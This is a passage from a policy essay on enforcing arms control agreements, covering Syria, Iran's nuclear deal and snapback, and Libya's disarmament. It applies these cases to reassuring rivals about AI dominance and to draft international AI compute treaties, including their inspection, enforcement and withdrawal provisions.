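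Critics consider this a broken promise that damaged American credibility. Obama's defenders reply that the threat removed far more chemical weapons than bombing could have. Their case is strong for the declared stock, since bombing a chemical depot may spread the poison. A doubtful threat may have been enough because Washington was asking for little. President Bashar al-Assad could give up the declared weapons and keep fighting the war with conventional ones.

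The deal did much less to prevent later chemical attacks. The Security Council had warned that it would impose measures if Syria violated the agreement, but doing so required another vote, which Russia could veto. From 2014 government forces attacked with chlorine, which Syria could legally possess because it has many civilian uses. Syria had also kept the ability to attack with sarin. In 2015 the Council set up a joint investigation with the Convention's inspectorate to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed the government for several chlorine attacks, and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions that February. In November Russia blocked the renewal of the investigation, which left the Council without a body to identify those responsible for attacks.

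The United States punished Syria without the Council's approval. Within three days of the Khan Shaykhun attack, President Trump had 59 cruise missiles fired at the air base that Washington said Syrian aircraft had used to launch it. A year later, after a chemical attack on the town of Douma, American, British and French forces struck three sites. The strikes were fast but brief, and Assad may have found them tolerable, since the 2017 strike did not prevent the Douma attack. Inspectors gained real cooperation only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024, which fits Roberts's observation about changes of government.

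### The Iran deal and the reversed veto

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, far below the roughly 90 per cent typical of weapons, and to keep only a small stock. American officials estimated that this extended the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, Iran got relief from UN, American and European sanctions. Inspectors could closely monitor its reactors and enrichment plants but had no routine access to its military bases. Coe and Vaynman think Iran could not safely have offered more, because inspections of the bases might have given the United States a list of targets.

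The drafters of the Iran nuclear deal knew that Russia or China might veto new sanctions, so they had the Security Council vote on continuing sanctions relief instead. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, explain this procedure, which diplomats called snapback. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent it.

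Snapback let a single government attribute a violation and decide on the penalty without persuading anyone else. It could also restore sanctions well within the year that Iran would have needed for breakout. The process took a little over two months, including about 35 days for the deal's dispute procedure.

Iran had no protection equivalent to snapback, the mechanism that let other parties to the 2015 nuclear deal restore UN sanctions. If another party broke its promises, Iran could complain and eventually stop keeping its own, but stopping would give the others grounds to trigger snapback.

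President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had consistently found Iran within the main limits. He objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. Iran continued to comply for about a year while European governments looked for ways to keep trade going, but the payment channel they created completed only one transaction. From mid-2019, Iran exceeded the limits in stages.

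The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal greatly weakened the remaining threat, the return of UN sanctions known as snapback. Snapback could deter Iran only by taking away the benefits of the deal, and American sanctions had already taken away most of them. Even if the United States had stayed in the deal, Iran might have complied only until the limits expired.

The Europeans hesitated to use snapback because it would have ended what was left of the agreement. They began the dispute process in January 2020 and then extended its deadline indefinitely. The United States tried to trigger snapback that August, but most Security Council members said it could no longer do so because it had left the agreement.

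### Strikes, sanctions and war

Detection of Iran's nuclear escalation worked well for years. According to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, a transcript of a Security Council meeting in July 2026, Britain's representative said that more than 60 IAEA reports had described the escalation over six years. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. The United States had estimated a year earlier that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in a week or two, though building a usable weapon would take longer. The 30-day snapback process now took longer than Iran needed to produce the uranium for a bomb.

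Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian outlet's copy of an IAEA report, describes what followed. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the inspection rules it had accepted under the NPT. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The attacks also led to the cancellation of a round of American-Iranian nuclear talks.

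UN sanctions on Iran returned after the country had been bombed, and more than six years after it first exceeded the nuclear deal's limits. Britain, France and Germany had offered to extend snapback, the mechanism for restoring the sanctions, beyond its October 2025 expiry if Iran became more open about its nuclear programme. When talks failed, the three countries triggered it on 28 August (Davenport, 2025, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*). On 19 September the Security Council rejected a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions took effect again on 28 September.

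The snapback procedure overcame the veto but could not make any state enforce the sanctions. Russia and China maintain that snapback never took effect and that the resolution behind it expired on 18 October 2025. At the July 2026 meeting they tried to stop the Council from discussing the matter but lost the vote 11 to 2, with two abstentions. Both can still ignore the sanctions in their own trade, and China is the main buyer of Iran's oil.

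On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the fighting and lead to a nuclear agreement within 60 days. Iran was to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. France accused Iran of breaking the memorandum by attacking ships, and on 10 July Trump said the ceasefire was over, according to CNA's *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (2026). By early December, the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports. CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war* quotes Trump as saying, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer."

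States have responded far more harshly to Iran than to North Korea, which has faced sanctions but no comparable attack. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. In October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the agency had seen no attempt to rebuild any of the damaged sites. The strikes seem to have set back Iran's enrichment more than years of sanctions had.

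Bombing Iran's nuclear sites also made further violations harder to detect. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since the first strikes and do not know where the enriched uranium is. The IAEA says it has lost track of Iran's centrifuge production and stocks and cannot recover that knowledge. The agency can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, though this does not prove that Iran is building a bomb.

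The penalties may also have made a bomb more attractive. In December 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said there was a debate inside the country about changing its nuclear doctrine, and that the religious ruling against nuclear weapons had belonged to the late supreme leader (Garowe Online's *Iran claims five tankers hit in Hormuz*). Araghchi had an obvious interest in alarming Washington, but Iran lost the benefits of the deal while it was complying and was attacked while it was negotiating, so it has little reason to believe new limits would protect it.

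Iran's dispute over inspections now resembles Iraq's. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended. He also suggested that the IAEA's request was probably meant to show how well American weapons had worked. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that in November Iran, Russia and China called for credible guarantees against further attack before inspections fully resumed. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no state may suspend its safeguards obligations on its own.

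The four Western governments are right about the law, and Iran may be using the risk of attack as an excuse to hide its uranium. But the risk is real, because inspectors who found the missing material would have to report where it was, and Iran has little reason to expect that the United States and Israel would then refrain from attacking it.

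## Promises not to attack or exploit states that comply

Iran is asking for a negative assurance when it demands guarantees against further attack. Governments that distrust such assurances often point to Libya. It gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and eight years later Western air forces helped rebels overthrow its government.

### What Libya gave up and what it received

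On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would abandon its nuclear weapons programme, destroy its chemical weapons and longer-range missiles, and accept international inspections. The nuclear programme, begun in 1970, had never come close to producing a bomb, but Libya was still spending heavily on it. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of how the United States and Britain coerced Libya, the government paid A. Q. Khan between $100 million and $200 million in late 2001 or early 2002 for a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

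Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, estimated that Libya had been five years away from a nuclear weapon. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, the historian who interviewed him calls this estimate unrealistic. But if senior officials believed it, they thought they were giving up something valuable.

During secret talks in 2003, the Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees. American and British negotiators said Libya had to disarm first, and they offered only informal reassurance. An American diplomat had already told the Libyans that Washington had no interest in overthrowing their government, and President Bush sent Gaddafi a message expressing his "personal desire for friendship".

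Even this weak reassurance seems to have mattered. In 2001 Bush warned Gaddafi, through the president of Algeria, that he would destroy Libya's weapons if Libya did not, and Libya responded by expanding its weapons programme. In October 2003 American and British agents seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. They showed the Libyans what they knew but did not make the seizure public. Saif al-Islam said later that this discretion convinced his father the two countries were not looking for an excuse to attack.

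Saddam Hussein's capture that December almost ended the talks, because Gaddafi feared he would be next. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, phoned Gaddafi and promised that Britain and the United States would "respond positively" if he admitted to the programmes and gave them up.

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, attributed Libya's decision to the invasion of Iraq. The invasion probably frightened Gaddafi, but the sequence of events fits the earlier point that a threat works only if compliance brings safety. The evidence comes mostly from interviews and memoirs, since nobody knows what happened to the Libyan government's records.

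The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya and then, in May 2006, restored full diplomatic relations. But the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* reports that by late 2004 Libyan officials had been frustrated that the security assurances and weapons they expected had not arrived.

Britain finally put a promise in writing on 26 June 2006, in a joint letter with Libya (United Nations, 2006). Each country undertook not to threaten or use force against the other's territory or political independence. They also recalled a commitment not to organise or encourage civil unrest in each other's countries. This commitment came close to addressing what Gaddafi feared most. According to his son, he had worried that disarming would make it easier for Western powers to support an uprising against him.

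Britain also promised to seek action by the UN Security Council if anyone attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons. The United States had no plans to sign anything similar, and an American official called the idea premature, as Nguyen reported in *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances*.

### The intervention of 2011

An uprising against Gaddafi began in February 2011, and his forces advanced on the rebels. On 17 March the Security Council approved a no-fly zone and "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. The United States, Britain, France and other countries began bombing Libyan government forces. Common Dreams' *Libya Intervention More Questionable in Rear View Mirror* (2013) recounts how a humanitarian operation became an effort to change the government, with outside powers training and arming the rebels and giving them intelligence. Tripoli fell in August, and rebels killed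 Gaddafi in October.

*They Will Laugh at Us* concludes that both Britain and the United States broke their word. Britain has a partial defence, because the Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians. But helping rebels overthrow a government is hard to reconcile with a promise to respect its independence. The American case is less clear, because Washington never put its assurance in writing.

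The 2003 bargain with Libya hardly came up when President Obama and his advisers decided to intervene there, and no senior official seems to have mentioned it. In his memoir, Obama recalls that a few younger staff members worried that attacking Libya might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons. The discussion then moved on. The loss from breaking a promise, R in the earlier inequality, can restrain a government only if someone involved in the decision takes it into account.

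Other governments noticed what happened to Libya. North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's 2003 bargain "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", in a statement quoted by National Review (2011). In 2011, North Korean diplomats also complained at the Conference on Disarmament that nuclear powers could withdraw their assurances "at any time as they are unilateral, conditional and not legally binding" (38 North's *Negative Security Assurance and Nuclear Diplomacy* (2023)). Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, compared the West's rewards to Libya with giving a child candy.

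It is harder to say whether Libya's fate changed what these governments did. North Korea had rejected the Libyan path as early as January 2004, when a spokesman said that hoping for a change in its position was as foolish as "expecting a shower from a clear sky" (UPI (2004)). Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death. Libya probably gave both governments a better argument for a policy they already preferred. It is also unclear whether keeping Libya's nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi, since the country might well have had no working bomb by 2011.

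By 2011 Bush and Blair had left office, and their successors intervened for reasons that had nothing to do with weapons. Libya also had little left to deter an attack. A state that accepted limits on AI while a rival pulled ahead could face both problems on a larger scale.

### Why a leader in AI would find restraint hard to prove

In their proposal for American restraint, Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean threatening another state's survival with a decisive strategic advantage. They do not assume that AI will make trampling possible, but they argue that the United States should be willing to renounce it if that makes a preventive war less likely.

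The US government would make the promise, even though private companies build the most advanced American AI systems. Foreign governments may not see much difference between the two. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated leading Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why promises of restraint are especially hard to believe. They call one the power shift problem. Other states can still resist the United States today, so its current behaviour may reveal little about what it would do if they could not. If AI made the American economy many times bigger, a penalty that looks large now, such as losing a few hundred billion dollars, might also become trivial.

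The other, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change. New leaders take office, as they did in Washington and London between 2003 and 2011, and leaders already in office may want more as domination comes within reach. A rival could therefore trust an American president's promises and still doubt that the next president would keep them.

### A worked example

The appendices to *Demonstrating Restraint* contain a simple model of this problem. A leading state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival has to choose between attacking now and waiting. The rival does not know whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. Suppose that:

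- a preventive war would cost each side 20
- an aggressive leader would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage, while a restrained leader would gain nothing
- the rival would lose 100 if the leader exploited it
- both sides get 0 if there is no war and no exploitation

Now suppose the leader can try to reassure its rival by incurring a sunk cost, such as scrapping expensive weapons. A restrained leader would accept a cost of up to 20, because avoiding war saves it 20. An aggressive leader would accept up to 120, because it avoids the same war and then gains 100. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any cost that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing the leader incur it.

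Sunk costs can work better for promises to defend an ally than for promises of restraint. A government that cares little about an ally has less reason to spend money on its defence, but the government with the worst intentions has the most to gain from spending money to seem harmless. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader pays them whether or not it uses its advantage to attack or exploit others.

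A penalty that falls only on a leader that exploits its rival is more useful. In this example, it would have to be at least 100. An aggressive leader would then gain nothing by exploiting its advantage, so the rival could safely wait without knowing which kind of leader it faced.

Audience costs are unlikely to be large enough to hold a state to its promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Foreign governments usually punish one another by withholding future cooperation, but a state with a decisive advantage would need little cooperation. Patell and Guest think audience costs would still have some effect, because a country that could outgrow its rivals might prefer that to ruling the world as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough on its own.

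If the penalty is too small, the rival has to worry that the leader's intentions will change. Let p be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival's expected loss is 100p if it waits and 20 if it goes to war, so it will wait only if p is no more than 0.20. If the chance of such a change were 5 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would pass 0.20 in the fifth year.

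Real governments would be less certain about the technology than the rival in this model, which makes reassurance easier. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. The rival would estimate the overall risk at 24 per cent, just above the 20 per cent at which it would attack. If American reassurance lowered the 80 per cent to 50 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 15 per cent and the rival would wait, even though it still thought the United States was as likely as not to abuse its advantage.

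The assurance may not have to last forever. A rival that expected to catch up in five years would need to trust it only until then.

### Deposits, locks and legal limits

The United States could create a larger penalty by placing valuable assets in escrow with a third party and losing them if it broke its promise. This is a reducible cost, since a state that kept its word would get the assets back or keep the use of them. Unlike an audience cost, the penalty would not depend on angry voters.

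Repaying the deposit creates a problem, because an aggressive government could wait until it had the deposit back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could place many chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely for as long as the arrangement lasted. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

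Choosing the size of the deposit is also hard. In the worked example, it would have to be worth at least 100 to an aggressive leader, and a country made rich by AI might not miss a sum that Congress would consider enormous today. Patell and Guest mention assets that AI would not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts, but the threat of losing these seems unlikely to deter a government that was ready to dominate the world.

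A state with a decisive advantage might also take the deposit back by force. The holder could reduce this risk by destroying the deposit as soon as it saw an attack on anyone, so that the attacker would have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time.

In the model, the leader also forfeits its deposit if the rival attacks first. A real agreement would presumably return the deposit to the victim of an attack, but someone would then have to determine who attacked first.

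Patell and Guest consider two other automatic mechanisms. A kill switch could cut the power to American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike (a surprise attack designed to prevent retaliation). Weapons could also have built-in locks that let them fire only after an enemy attack. Both systems would have to detect an attack while one side or the other was trying to fool them. A lock that stopped a missile from working over a particular country would be simpler, because it would only have to determine the missile's location. But such locks would reassure rivals only if they covered a large part of the American arsenal and rivals could check that nobody had removed them.

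All of these ideas are far from current policy. More conventional measures include appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and writing respect for sovereignty into the documents in which AI developers specify how their systems should behave. Congress could also tighten its control over secret weapons programmes and decisions to use force.

Laws on the use of force would need careful drafting. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. It might not have covered a strike by autonomous weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. During the Libyan intervention, the Obama administration argued that its air strikes did not amount to "hostilities", so the 60-day legal limit did not apply. A foreign government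 that knew this history would have reason to discount an American law against first strikes.

None of these measures is likely to be enough alone, but Patell and Guest hope that several together might be. The example with uncertain rivals suggests why even modest measures could help.

### Removing the ability to exploit

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible, whatever a later government wanted. A credible one would solve both the power shift and type shift problems.

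One version would keep dangerous abilities out of AI systems, such as the ability to design new superweapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Such abilities may appear on their own as AI becomes generally more capable, so developers would have to find and remove them. Another version would leave the abilities in place but train the systems to refuse to use them against other countries, even on government orders. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can cheaply undo much of this training.

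A rival would have to confirm that every AI system it knew about was safe and that no powerful secret system existed. The first could require access to closely guarded technology, and the second might require tracking most of the country's computing power. The United States would be reluctant to let China inspect it so closely, partly because Chinese inspectors might learn how to build better AI. The same conflict between openness and security made weapons inspections difficult in Iraq.

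Dual use is a further problem. Even if an AI system always refused to help design weapons, engineers could use its discoveries in materials science to build one without further help from it. Preventing this would mean restricting AI research much more broadly and losing many medical and scientific benefits.

The guarantee would also have to hold when one AI system replaces another. Developers already use AI to build better AI, so a safe system could help create a successor without the same limits. Each system could in principle refuse to work on a successor that lacked them. But safety researchers generally want people to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong. This arrangement would deliberately prevent people from changing some of those goals, so any mistake in the original rules could become permanent.

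Foreclosure guarantees are therefore the most convincing kind of restraint in theory, but probably the hardest to provide. Narrow versions, such as a verified limit on one type of weapon, seem more realistic but would leave a rival worried about other threats.

### Keeping the balance of power or protecting sovereignty

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie discuss AI chips with an extra processor that could report the chip's past uses or block forbidden ones. They distinguish between promises that would keep any country from getting too far ahead and promises that would let one country lead without threatening the others' survival.

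They call promises of the former kind balance-of-power guarantees, and describe several versions.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of models, their training data or total training FLOP | Relatively easy to check with special chips | Better algorithms would still make AI more capable |
| Limit each country's total data-centre computing power | Needs tracking of chip supplies but no special chips | Countries could still improve their algorithms |
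| Limit the measured abilities of AI systems | Targets what rivals actually fear | Developers could try to cheat on the tests, and a country with more chips could run more copies |
| Share access to the best models | Rivals could use the models privately without being able to copy them | The leader gives up much of its advantage |
| Let each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing power | Gives a country that is behind a way to slow the leader | Each side's economy would depend on the other's restraint |
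| Develop the most advanced AI in one international project | No member would have a private lead | Demands a great deal of political trust |
| Limit the size of armed forces | Fairly easy to check without special chips | Inadequate if one country's technology moves far ahead |

Under a balance-of-power guarantee, a rival does not have to trust the leading country's intentions as much, because that country would not gain a decisive advantage. But the leading country would have to give up something very valuable, and the parties would have to agree on what balance to preserve.

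Sovereignty guarantees, such as a pledge not to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, require less of the leader. There is a precedent for limiting known technologies. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, though the United States withdrew in 2002. Unforeseen inventions would be much harder to cover because inspectors would need to monitor a country's entire research effort. Aarne and Petrie note that this might become less far-fetched if AI systems on monitored chips did most of the research.

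Aarne and Petrie also describe a broader promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that could threaten others, which would also protect countries without nuclear weapons. Special chips might one day confirm that a drone's AI would refuse to take part in an offensive operation, though they acknowledge that this is among their most speculative ideas. The AI would need a rule for when a strike on enemy territory counts as defence, and soldiers and lawyers already disagree about that.

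Leading countries would much prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, while countries that were behind would have reason to hold out for a balance of power. Aarne and Petrie point out that the countries that are behind have the most leverage early, while their armies and economies still matter. By late 2004, Libya had lost its centrifuges and most of its leverage, and it was still waiting for assurances.

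### Why nuclear deterrence may limit the danger

The problem would be smaller if AI could not provide a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. James Fearon argues that it probably cannot in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed country can destroy its enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. This is why North Korea, despite its tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion by the United States. Fearon argues that an economy transformed by AI would not change this, just as America's existing wealth has not.

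To escape this situation, a leader in AI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets. A surprise attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at about the same time. If the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and each attempt was independent, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 37 per cent. Nobody could rehearse the operation realistically, so even a very intelligent AI system would struggle to calculate the odds of success. The defender could make the attack harder by using decoys and moving its weapons at random.

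Missile defence faces similar difficulties. An attacker could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Fearon suggests that a worried government could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities or hide them on the seabed. He links Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly to its concerns about American missile defences and the US withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

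Fearon admits that some imaginable forms of AI would defeat these measures. If AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, for example, he is not sure what anyone could do. But he objects to discussions that assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could work under that assumption. His case seems strong for countries with large, well-protected nuclear forces, but it is weaker for countries with small forces that an attacker might find more easily.

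If Fearon is right, the worked example changes a great deal. Suppose the threat of nuclear retaliation reduces an aggressive leader's possible gain from 100 to 10 and the rival's possible loss from 100 to 15. The rival would still lose 20 by fighting a preventive war, so it would have no reason to start one, even if it were certain that the leader was aggressive. A penalty of only 10 would now be enough to deter the leader, and an audience cost or a modest deposit might provide it.

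Nuclear deterrence would not remove every reason to attack. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. A government might attack because it wrongly expected to lose its deterrent. The state ahead in AI could try to reduce that fear by not interfering with its rival's nuclear forces and by accepting limits on missile defence. These commitments would be easier to check than a general promise of good behaviour, though they would not cover cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons.

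A frightened country might also protect its deterrent in ways that could be dangerous. For example, hiding bombs in foreign cities would preserve deterrence but create new risks of theft, accident and panic. Fearon accepts that this kind of arms racing could be costly and risky. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

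His argument also offers little reassurance to most of the world. He expects AI could help a country seize territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or disputed territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. For instance, better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region early in an attack on Taiwan. States without nuclear weapons would still have to rely on the leader's restraint or on a nuclear-armed ally. Under an AI compute agreement, many of them would also have to accept limits on technology that might otherwise help them defend themselves.

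## What draft AI compute agreements say about defection

The United States and China have reached a few understandings about AI, but none includes a penalty for breaking it. The detailed rules for dealing with defection come from agreements that researchers have drafted for governments to consider.

### What governments have agreed so far

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the White House and China's State Council. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

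*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit between the United States and China ended without a formal AI agreement. According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the hotline would work or which agencies would use it. Trump said he would not share American advances while the United States was so far ahead.

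In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. Under a compute agreement, a working channel could let a government ask about suspicious activity as soon as it noticed it. Neither side is currently bound by a limit on computing.

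Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, according to The Straits Times. Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

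TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult, since an officer who approves every target an AI system suggests still counts as "involved". In 2024, President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024)).

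Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA also signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies are supposed to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the reports. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

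A company that ignored the accord would face political and investor pressure but no new legal penalty, as Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains. The accord therefore relies on something like audience costs. It offers China little reassurance, because the companies did not promise to limit their training runs and the auditors report to the companies' own boards.

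### Who decides under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft of November 2025 would cap new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of any existing model at 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues added the lower limit because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download some of these models, so an agreement could not stop people from using them, but it might stop people from making them much more capable.

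If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the draft treats the work as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. This removes one likely argument about attribution, because an accuser would have to show that someone did too much computation but not why.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could make decisions only if both agreed. Both would have to approve any challenge inspection, a visit to a site where someone suspects a violation. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, much as Russia could veto Security Council action to help Ukraine.

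*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is another version of MIRI's proposal. It sets the same limits on training but distributes power differently.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | The UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected members |
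| Challenge inspections | Both countries must agree | A majority must agree |
| Training runs that need approval | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing | An international agency reviews them, and silence for 30 days counts as approval |
| Information about declared runs | The United States and China receive all of it | The agency shares it only if it finds a violation |
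| Amendments | The Council must agree unanimously | No party may object |

Under the book's version, eight of the 15 Council members could order an inspection in the United States or China against that country's wishes. This would make cheating by either country easier to establish, although the other members would still have to persuade it to let the inspectors in. A great power might also refuse to join an agreement in which smaller states could outvote it. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China control because they think no AI agreement could work without the two countries.

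Both versions let the inspected country reject individual inspectors, and both limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

### From a complaint to military force

Under Article XI of the draft, a party that suspects a violation sends a complaint to the country concerned. That country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to provide an explanation. If this does not settle the matter, the complainant can take it to the Executive Council. The Council can then require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

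Under Article XII, protective actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A party may take such action if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The target may be a country that never signed. Protective actions have to be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency they should follow milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

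The article also bars the attacker from using the attack as a pretext to take territory, overthrow a government or pursue wider military aims. The attacker must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and stop when they are met. These limits write the assurance that Schelling thought a threat needs into the treaty. In return, the other parties promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression and not to retaliate against it.

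Article XII allows any party to respond to a violation but does not require any party to do so. On the five questions in the earlier checklist, the trigger is fairly clear, but there is no required action or deadline, and each party decides for itself whether to respond. A government that signed this text would not know whether the other parties would act to stop a violator.

The Council reviews each protective action afterwards. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the Council would presumably need consensus to find that an attack was unjustified, so the United States or China could block such a finding about its own attack.

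### Leaving the agreement

The If Anyone Builds It draft allows a party to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording comes from arms treaties such as the NPT, but the notice period is 12 months instead of three. During that year, the departing state must either send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad, under the international agency's control, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other states may still take protective action if it tries to build superintelligence. The draft by Scher and colleagues has nearly identical terms, except that Council members help supervise the process.

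Under the MIRI draft, all parties would accept in advance that a state cannot leave the agreement and keep its AI hardware. This would close a gap that North Korea exploited in 2003, when it left the NPT with its reactor and plutonium.

But a state leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to surrender the chips it needed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective, citing North Korea as the example. The promise not to retaliate binds only parties, so it would also lapse when the state left.

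### How long a breakout would take

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose that a training run uses 40 per cent of this capacity, since chips spend some of their time waiting for data. The time a run takes, in seconds, is then

t = F / (N × 10¹⁵ × 0.4),

where F is the total number of operations and N is the number of chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 16 chips about five years and 10,000 chips about 2.9 days.

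Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips could do it in two years, assuming 50 per cent utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. They also estimate how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes. The results below combine those detection estimates with the slower 40 per cent figures.

| H100 chips | How easy the cluster is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
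|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Owners need not declare it | 5 years | 99 years |
| 100 | Probably hard | 9.5 months | 16 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 1.6 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 2.9 days | 58 days |
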